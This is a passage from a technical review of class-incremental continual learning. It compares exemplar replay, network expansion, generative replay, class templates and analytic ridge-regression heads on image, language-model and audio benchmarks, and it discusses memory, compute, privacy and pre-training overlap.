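Cho and colleagues made a more convincing comparison by training new networks from scratch on the same exemplars and new data. With 40% of the old data, the fresh network reached 69.96%, below the 71.60% of the network that had continued from earlier stages. The fresh network led by 76.02% to 73.29% with 60% of the old data, and by 78.94% to 75.71% with 80%. The earlier training therefore helped when old data were scarce but hurt performance when more were available.

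Weight Space Consolidation is meant to remove that handicap with little overhead. A quarter of the way through each task, it finds the 80% of weights with the weakest or least consistent gradients and moves them halfway back to their values before the task. For the rest of the task, it keeps a running average of all the weights, which becomes the final network. In a test with 200 exemplars per class, moving the weights back without averaging gave 70.81%, averaging alone gave 72.33% and both together gave 73.57%. Averaging therefore seems to account for more of the gain than moving the weights back, which is the step meant to restore plasticity.

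### Large buffers for language models

Cho and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, on the TRACE benchmark. The model learned eight tasks in turn, including summarizing meetings, completing code, answering science questions and classifying statements about monetary policy. The scores are averages over the eight tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Share of old data kept | Replay | Replay training time | Weight Space Consolidation |
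|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 138 minutes | – |
| 20% | 0.33 | 315 minutes | 0.38 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 351 minutes | 0.42 |
| 60% | 0.38 | 395 minutes | 0.46 |
| 80% | 0.38 | 449 minutes | 0.45 |

Replay was much less effective here than with images. Keeping 20% of the old data more than doubled the training time without improving the score, and keeping more than 40% brought no further gain. Weight Space Consolidation did better than replay but took slightly longer. Methods that train a separate model for each task and merge them afterward scored between 0.36 and 0.45, but they have to hold all eight models in memory.

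With 60% of the data, Weight Space Consolidation's average lead over replay came entirely from two of the eight tasks. It scored 0.57 to replay's 0.13 on the monetary-policy task and 0.47 to 0.18 on the science questions. On the other six tasks, it was slightly worse on average. The results therefore don't show a general improvement, and they come from a model with only about a billion parameters.

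### Devices, privacy and data that may not be kept

Cheap storage in a data center doesn't help a device that has to learn locally. Verwimp and colleagues point to devices in remote places with restricted internet access and devices that collect too much data to send. Such devices are short of both memory and computing power. On the smallest ones, reading and writing memory can use up to 99% of the energy, so even a buffer that fits may take too much energy to replay often.

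Privacy is another reason to keep data on the device or not store it at all. Verwimp and colleagues cite a 2022 press report that a robot vacuum cleaner had sent pictures from inside people's homes, some sensitive, to its manufacturer for labeling and further training. Pictures that never leave the home can't be exposed in this way, but the robot must then learn with its own limited memory.

Law or company policy can also require deleting data, even when storage is cheap. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation includes a "right to be forgotten", which can apply when people withdraw permission to keep their data. Many companies' own policies require them to delete data after a few months.

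Prabhu and colleagues reply that small buffers are a poor solution to this problem. If the data must be deleted, keeping 20 images per class still breaks the rule, and the learning algorithm should not be choosing which people's pictures to keep. Deleting every image isn't enough either, because a trained network retains information about its training data. They cite Haim and colleagues (2022), who reconstructed many training examples from the weights of a trained network. Continual learning can even make the problem worse, since its purpose is to preserve what the network learned from data that are no longer available.

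Deleting the buffer reduces the privacy risk but isn't enough to protect privacy. Anyone who obtains a buffer has the original pictures, while reconstructing them from a network takes effort and may recover only some of them. To remove a person's data from the model as well, the owner has to retrain it without that data or edit it to remove the data's influence.

Separate networks make it easier to remove the influence of deleted data, because only the network trained on that data needs retraining. DER lacks this advantage because its later backbones also train on exemplars from earlier tasks, so one picture can influence several backbones.

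### Which limit favors which remedy

Exemplars are the better choice when memory is limited and the images are small. With 8 MB for CIFAR-100, one ordinary backbone and 2,000 images beat ten tiny networks. Added networks compare more favorably when the images are larger. A method such as GRACE, which merges backbones and uses the freed memory for exemplars, can do better than either approach alone if there is enough computing time for the additional training.

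When computation is the main limit, the best choice is usually plain replay from a large store, with as many training steps as the budget allows. Added networks require a lot of computation even when they take no more memory than the exemplars. At the tenth stage, DER runs nine frozen backbones forward on each image and trains a tenth. If a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, DER needs the equivalent of 12 forward passes per image, compared with 3 for a single network. Replay with 7,431 exemplars processes more images, but over all ten stages it still needs about a third less computation than DER with 2,000 exemplars. It also needs less computation to make predictions.

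These comparisons are all class-incremental. If the model is given the task identity, freezing the old weights is enough to prevent forgetting, and exemplars help much less.

If no old data may be kept, adding networks is the only one of the two remedies available. In Cho and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, DER averaged 53.37% without exemplars, 10.6 points less than with 20 exemplars per class. Plain replay averaged 26.07% without exemplars, when it is just sequential training, and 48.63% with 20 per class, which is still lower than DER's average without any.

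## Methods that keep neither exemplars nor a growing network

A learner that isn't allowed to keep old images can still avoid adding a network for every task. In place of the images, it can store a generator that imitates the old data, a short description of each class, or running totals computed from the data. The most accurate of these methods also rely on a backbone trained before the first task.

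### Replaying generated images and features

In generative replay, when a new task arrives, a copy of the old generator produces imitations of old images, and a copy of the old classifier labels them. The current generator and classifier then train on these images together with the new ones. The learner stores the generator's weights, which take the same space after any number of tasks.

Generative replay works well on digits, even when the generated digits are few or poor. In *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* (van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias, 2020), each batch normally combined 128 new digits with 128 generated ones. With a single generated digit per batch, the network was still more accurate across all ten digits than every method without replay. Shrinking the generator's hidden layers to ten units made the generated digits visibly worse but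 lowered accuracy only moderately. When the researchers reset the network before each task, so it had to relearn the old digits from replay alone, a few poor generated digits were no longer enough.

Photographs are much harder to imitate. The generator has to reproduce the backgrounds, lighting and poses of many kinds of object, and learn them one task at a time. During later tasks it trains partly on its own output, so its errors can build up. On CIFAR-100, the generated images were too poor to be useful, and in the 2022 comparison generative replay scored 9.67%, only 2 points above sequential training.

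Brain-inspired replay generates features instead of pixels. Van de Ven and colleagues trained the convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, froze them, and trained the generator to reproduce their outputs. These outputs are easier to reproduce than pixels because the layers discard much of the detail in a picture. The layers must stay frozen, or the generated features would no longer match those of real images. The generator can also produce features for a chosen class, using a few stored numbers per class. Combined with synaptic intelligence, the method reached about 34% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Moving from pixels to features had the largest effect of all the changes to ordinary generative replay.

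### One template or small model per class

For nearest-average classification, the learner only has to store the average features of each class. ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer, outputs 768 features. At 4 bytes each, an average takes 3,072 bytes, the same as one uncompressed CIFAR image. Storage grows by one average per class, but the averages replace an ordinary classification head, which would grow at the same rate.

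How well classifying by the nearest class average works depends largely on the features. On CIFAR-100, this method scored 9.97% without a pre-trained backbone in *Prediction Error-Based Classification for Class-Incremental Learning* (Zając, Tuytelaars and van de Ven, 2023). It scored 76.21% with a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on ImageNet in *Beyond Point-wise Neural Collapse* (Yi, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

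A single average can also misrepresent a class. Suppose half of a class's images have a feature value of −3 and the other half 3, so the average is 0. If another class's images all have the value 1, an image at 3 is closer to that class's average than to its own. Yi and colleagues therefore group each class's features into several clusters, and score an image by its similarity to both the overall average and the nearest cluster. This raised final accuracy from 76.21% to 78.29% on CIFAR-100 and from 80.49% to 85.96% on CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. Memory still grows with the number of classes, and each class now adds several templates.

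Zając and colleagues train a small network for each class, using only images of that class, to imitate the outputs of a frozen network with random weights that all classes share. A network tends to imitate well only on inputs like those it trained on, so the system assigns an image to the class whose network makes the smallest error. The method never compares classes during training, and it gives the same result whether classes arrive one at a time or in groups.

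They tested this without pre-training and with one pass through the data, giving the replay methods buffers of 500 exemplars. On CIFAR-100, the class networks reached 26.54% accuracy. The best replay method reached 15.57% when classes arrived one at a time and 28.64% when they arrived ten at a time. On house-number digits arriving two at a time, replay reached 86.50% and the class networks 68.70%.

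The number of networks grows with the number of classes, so the researchers made each network small to keep the total number of parameters equal to that of the other methods. The errors of different networks are also comparable only if the networks have trained for about the same time. Doubling the images of one CIFAR-10 class and halving those of another cut accuracy from 58.94% to 28.96%, and giving every class the same number of training steps raised it back to 55.84%.

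### Analytic learning

Analytic learning computes the head directly from running totals instead of training it by gradient descent. It requires a frozen backbone. Let x be an image's list of d features and y its list of targets, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. The head is a matrix W with one column of d weights per class. Ridge regression chooses the W that minimizes

Σ ‖Wᵀx − y‖² + λ‖W‖², summed over all images

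The first term is the squared error of the scores, and the second keeps the weights small, with λ setting its strength. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives

(G + λI) · W = H, with G = Σ x·xᵀ and H = Σ x·yᵀ

and therefore W = (G + λI)⁻¹ · H, where I is the identity matrix. G has d rows and d columns, and each entry is the sum, over all images, of one feature times another. H has one column per class, which is the sum of the features of that class's images.

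The images affect the solution only through these two sums, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. When a task arrives, the learner adds the new images' products to G, adds a column to H for each new class, and solves for W again. Apart from rounding, this gives the same head that ridge regression would find with all the data at once. *ACIL* (2022) brought this idea to class-incremental learning. It updates the previous solution instead of solving from scratch, and *DS-AL* (2024) proves that such an update gives the joint solution when the backbone is frozen.

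In the four-image example, A is at (−1, 1), B at (1, 1), C at (−1, −1) and D at (1, −1). With a negligible λ, the calculation goes as follows:

1. After task one, G has 2 in both diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere. The weights are half of each class's features, so A has (−0.5, 0.5) and B has (0.5, 0.5).
2. Task two adds the same amounts to G, so its diagonal entries become 4.
3. The weights are now a quarter of each class's features, such as (−0.25, 0.25) for A and (−0.25, −0.25) for C.

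The image of A scores 0.5 for A, 0 for B and C, and −0.5 for D. By symmetry, the model classifies all four images correctly, although it never had A and C at the same time.

G provides the comparison that regularization methods lack. If a new class has weights w, its squared scores on all the old images sum to wᵀGw, where G comes from the old tasks. In the regularization example, C ended up with weights (−1, 0). With G from task one, the formula gives 2, which is correct because C's scores on the images of A and B are 1 and −1. The targets for those scores are 0, so the learner can detect that the sum is too large without having the images.

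*Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) shows that with fixed features and squared error, the extra loss on an old task is exactly quadratic in how far the weights have moved from that task's best solution. The matrix of this quadratic is the average of x·xᵀ over the old task's data, where x is the feature vector. This result is closely related to EWC with its full importance matrix, which approximates the old loss with a quadratic function.

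### The memory the sums need

With 768 features and 100 classes, G has 589,824 entries and H has 76,800. Together they take 2.7 MB at four bytes per entry, while 2,000 uncompressed ImageNet-size images take 301 MB. G stays the same size as tasks are added, and H grows by 3,072 bytes with each new class.

The backbone takes much more memory than either sum. A ViT-B/16 has about 86 million parameters and takes 343 MB, and adding the sums brings the total to 346 MB. A ResNet18 with 2,000 exemplars also needs 346 MB, of which the network takes 44.7 MB and the exemplars take the rest. Replay with a ViT-B/16 would need 644 MB. Storing sums instead of exemplars therefore saves a lot of memory only if replay would have used an equally large backbone.

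Many analytic methods also widen the features by passing them through a fixed layer of random weights with thousands of outputs, because a linear head can separate classes more easily in a space with more dimensions. But the memory for G grows with the square of the number of features. With 10,000 features, G takes 400 MB, more than the 2,000 exemplars take.

Voss, Hale and colleagues (2026), in *Variance Restoration over Covariance Rank*, compress this matrix. They keep H and the diagonal of G exactly, and approximate the rest of G with at most a few hundred directions. On five benchmarks with a frozen ViT-B/16, this cut the memory for the sums from 404 MB to 38 MB, and accuracy stayed within 0.09 points of the uncompressed version. With equal memory, compressed sums over many features were more accurate than exact sums over fewer features in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 2.19 points.

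### Why the memory bounds still hold

The bound by Chen and colleagues applies to learners that keep the error on every task below a chosen limit. On the hardest sequences, such learners need memory that grows with the number of tasks. The fixed size of G does not contradict this bound, because analytic learning guarantees only the same solution as joint ridge regression, which can classify badly.

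Suppose a classifier uses one feature and a constant, and the feature is 0 and 1 for two images of class A and 2 and 100 for two images of class B. A threshold of 1.5 separates the classes. Ridge regression with a negligible λ misclassifies the image at 2, scoring it 0.34 for B and 0.66 for A, because the image at 100 flattens the fitted line. Fitting the regression to all four images at once would produce the same error.

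In the terms of Knoblauch and colleagues, the sums are a perfect memory for finding the linear head with the lowest squared error on fixed features. They don't contain enough information to find the best backbone, or even the linear head with the fewest classification errors.

### Features that cannot adapt

The sums are useful only while the backbone stays the same. If its weights change, G and H describe features the network no longer produces, and the learner can't recompute the sums without the old images. A common compromise is to adapt the backbone to the first task and then freeze it.

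Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this compromise with a ViT-B/16 in *Advancing Analytic Class-Incremental Learning through Vision-Language Calibration*. The table gives final accuracy on CIFAR-100.

| Training on the first task | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.61% | 84.64% |
| Prompts | 71.25% | 48.12% |
| Low-rank updates (LoRA) | 90.62% | 3.36% |
| Small added layers (adapters) | 90.80% | 89.39% |

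They attribute the failures to "representation rigidity", meaning that features tuned to the first classes may lack what later classes need. With 20 tasks, the first task has only five classes. But this can't fully explain the 3.36%, since the adapters trained on the same five classes worked well. LoRA also reached 77.27% on ImageNet-R with 20 tasks, compared with 69.95% for the untouched backbone.

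An audio experiment shows more clearly how the first task limits later ones. In *Exemplar-Free Analytic Learning for Multi-Label Audio Class-Incremental Learning*, Luo, Xiao and Dang (2026) trained an encoder on the first group of sounds, froze it, and added the rest of the 50 sound classes analytically. They measured mean average precision, which is high when clips that contain a sound rank above those that don't. With 30 classes in the first group, their method finished at 39.08%, 1.82 points below retraining on all the recordings, and Learning without Forgetting finished at 26.98%. The gap between their method and retraining grew to 3.54 points with 20 initial classes and 6.93 with ten. Part of the gap may come from missing labels, because only the new sounds were labeled at each stage, even in clips that also contained old ones.

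Two recent methods try to make the features more flexible. *AnaCP* (Momeni, Xiao and Liu, 2025) adds a layer that moves each image's features toward a target for its class. The targets are the class averages, shifted to make them less alike. The targets change as classes arrive, but the learner can recompute the layer from G and each class's average and image count. The final head is trained on features sampled around the averages, which is a form of generated replay. Momeni and colleagues report that, with a strong pre-trained backbone, the method's accuracy is comparable to that of joint training.

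VILA, by Zhao and colleagues, combines a backbone adapted to the first task with a frozen CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and their captions. CLIP adds features that the first task can't distort, but it roughly doubles the number of parameters. It also compares the image with the names of the most likely classes. VILA's random layer has 16,384 outputs, so G alone takes 1.07 GB.

### Classes the backbone may already know

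Pre-training can make a class-incremental test easier than it looks. The 200 classes of ImageNet-R all come from ImageNet, and the backbone used by Yi and colleagues had already been trained on labeled photographs of them, so only the head had not been trained on the "new" classes. By contrast, van de Ven and colleagues pre-trained on CIFAR-10 because its images are similar to those of CIFAR-100 but don't overlap with them.

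*CIFNet* (Dopico-Castro, Fontenla-Romero and colleagues, 2025) used a ResNet18 pre-trained without labels to avoid giving away the classes of ImageNet-100, but the backbone could still have learned features from pictures of those classes. With these frozen features, ACIL finished at 88.48% on ImageNet-100 and 67.11% on CIFAR-100. The two datasets differ in other ways, including image size, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of overlap with the pre-training data, but it does show that a high score on one dataset is a poor guide to the score on another.

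### Interference through the shared matrix

Each class has its own column in H, but all classes share G, so new images change the weights of old classes. In the four-image example, A's weights halved when C and D were added, and the class A score for A's image fell from 1 to 0.5. Luo and colleagues describe old weights as intact by construction, but their own formula changes them.

*SPARCL* (Hartley, Surio and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this drift when old and new features vary along the same directions. If s is the sum of the old images' squared features along one direction, and δ is the new images' contribution, an old class's weight in that direction is multiplied by (s + λ)/(s + δ + λ). In the example, s and δ are both 2, so the weight halves.

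Hartley and colleagues call this forgetting, but joint ridge regression gives exactly the same weights. The change reflects a compromise among more classes, and preventing it moves the head away from the joint solution. SPARCL prevents it by freezing the old classes' weights in the strongest directions. As written, its formula also gives new classes no weights in those directions, which should make them harder to recognize. The paper reports 94.52% on CIFAR-100, averaged over stages, compared with 90.05% for ACIL. These numbers are weak evidence because the main text and the appendix give different settings, and the appendix contains a checklist "for Real Runs".

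CIFNet avoids the drift by keeping the old classes' weights fixed and computing separate sums for each new class. But the sums for a new class then contain no old images, so the comparison with old classes is missing again. To restore it, Dopico-Castro and colleagues keep a buffer of 2,000 feature lists, which takes 4.1 MB. They estimate that the same number of ImageNet-size images would take 1,206 MB, but this assumes four bytes per color value, and the usual one byte gives 301 MB. On CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, CIFNet finished at 59.57%, well below ACIL, although its average over the stages was slightly higher than ACIL's. ACIL also widens its features, so the sums may not explain the whole difference.

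### Prompts for a frozen transformer

Prompt-based methods also freeze the backbone, but they adapt its features with learned prompts. L2P selects prompts from a shared pool, DualPrompt trains prompts for each task, and CODA-Prompt combines prompts in a weighted sum. A prompt of ten vectors with 768 numbers each takes 31 kB, so even a separate prompt for every task adds little memory.

Gradient descent trains both the prompts and the head, so learning new classes can degrade either one. Yi and colleagues tested the head separately by keeping CODA-Prompt's prompts and replacing its trained head with class averages. Final accuracy rose from 69.97% to 84.18% on the bird dataset and from 60.33% to 68.68% on ImageNet-R, but fell slightly on CIFAR-100. So on the first two datasets, much of the lost accuracy came from the head rather than the features.

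### Current accuracy with and without stored images

Zhao and colleagues compared recent methods that store no exemplars. The table gives final accuracy on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, on CUB-200 and a set of car models split into 20 tasks each, and averaged over 12 tests.

| Method | Design | CIFAR-100 | Birds | Cars | 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | prompts | 84.29% | 64.21% | 20.52% | 57.03% |
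| CODA-Prompt | prompts | 86.85% | 68.45% | 15.31% | 58.01% |
| TUNA | adapters | 91.09% | 88.46% | 54.05% | 75.27% |
| RanPAC | analytic | 86.40% | 88.93% | 66.81% | 77.61% |
| LoRanPAC | analytic, wider random layer | 91.32% | 90.25% | 70.17% | 79.64% |
| ENGINE | adapted CLIP | 79.29% | 78.54% | 89.49% | 77.42% |
| VILA | analytic, adapters and CLIP | 91.94% | 89.36% | 90.28% | 85.06% |

The first five rows are a reasonably fair comparison of designs because all use a ViT-B/16 without CLIP. Analytic learning did best of these overall, and its advantage over prompts was largest on the cars and birds. VILA's lead is harder to credit to its design. It beat LoRanPAC by 20 points on the cars, but ENGINE nearly matched VILA there, so CLIP's pre-training probably accounts for most of that gain.

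Dopico-Castro and colleagues compared the final accuracy of methods with and without exemplars, using a ResNet18 and ten classes per task. CORe50 contains video frames of 50 household objects.

| Method | Backbone | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 | CORe50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | trained from scratch | 40.76% | 40.18% | 45.83% |
| MEMO | trained from scratch, last layers copied for each task | 58.46% | 60.94% | 56.23% |
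| TagFex | pre-trained, then adapted and expanded | 69.30% | 73.32% | 52.53% |
| ACIL | pre-trained and frozen | 67.11% | 88.48% | 83.65% |

ACIL's lead over iCaRL and MEMO doesn't show that exemplars are unnecessary, because those two methods had 2,000 exemplars but no pre-training. TagFex is a fairer comparison, and it scored 2 points higher than ACIL on CIFAR-100 but much lower on the other two datasets. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stored data either, since TagFex also changes and enlarges its backbone. Training TagFex also used about 19 times as much energy as training CIFNet on CIFAR-100, and 58 times as much on ImageNet-100.

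Yi and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of stored images alone. They kept the ViT-B/16, the prompts and the clustered templates the same, and added one stored image per template. After each task, the learner runs these images through the network, without training on them, to measure how far their features have moved, and shifts the templates accordingly.

| Prompts | Stored images | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | Birds, 20 tasks | ImageNet-R, 40 tasks |
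|---|---|---|---|---|
| DualPrompt | no | 82.98% | 77.31% | 69.27% |
| DualPrompt | yes | 85.63% | 85.84% | 69.75% |
| CODA-Prompt | no | 87.56% | 85.75% | 70.67% |
| CODA-Prompt | yes | 89.67% | 86.17% | 71.85% |

The images helped in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 8.5 points. Yet LoRanPAC, which stores none, scored higher than every row here on CIFAR-100 and the birds. Its scores come from a different paper, but the two papers' scores for unmodified CODA-Prompt differ by only 0.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.5 on the birds, so the set-ups are probably similar. The most direct comparison with analytic learning would be a replay method that uses the same pre-trained transformer and trains on its exemplars, but none of these tests includes one.
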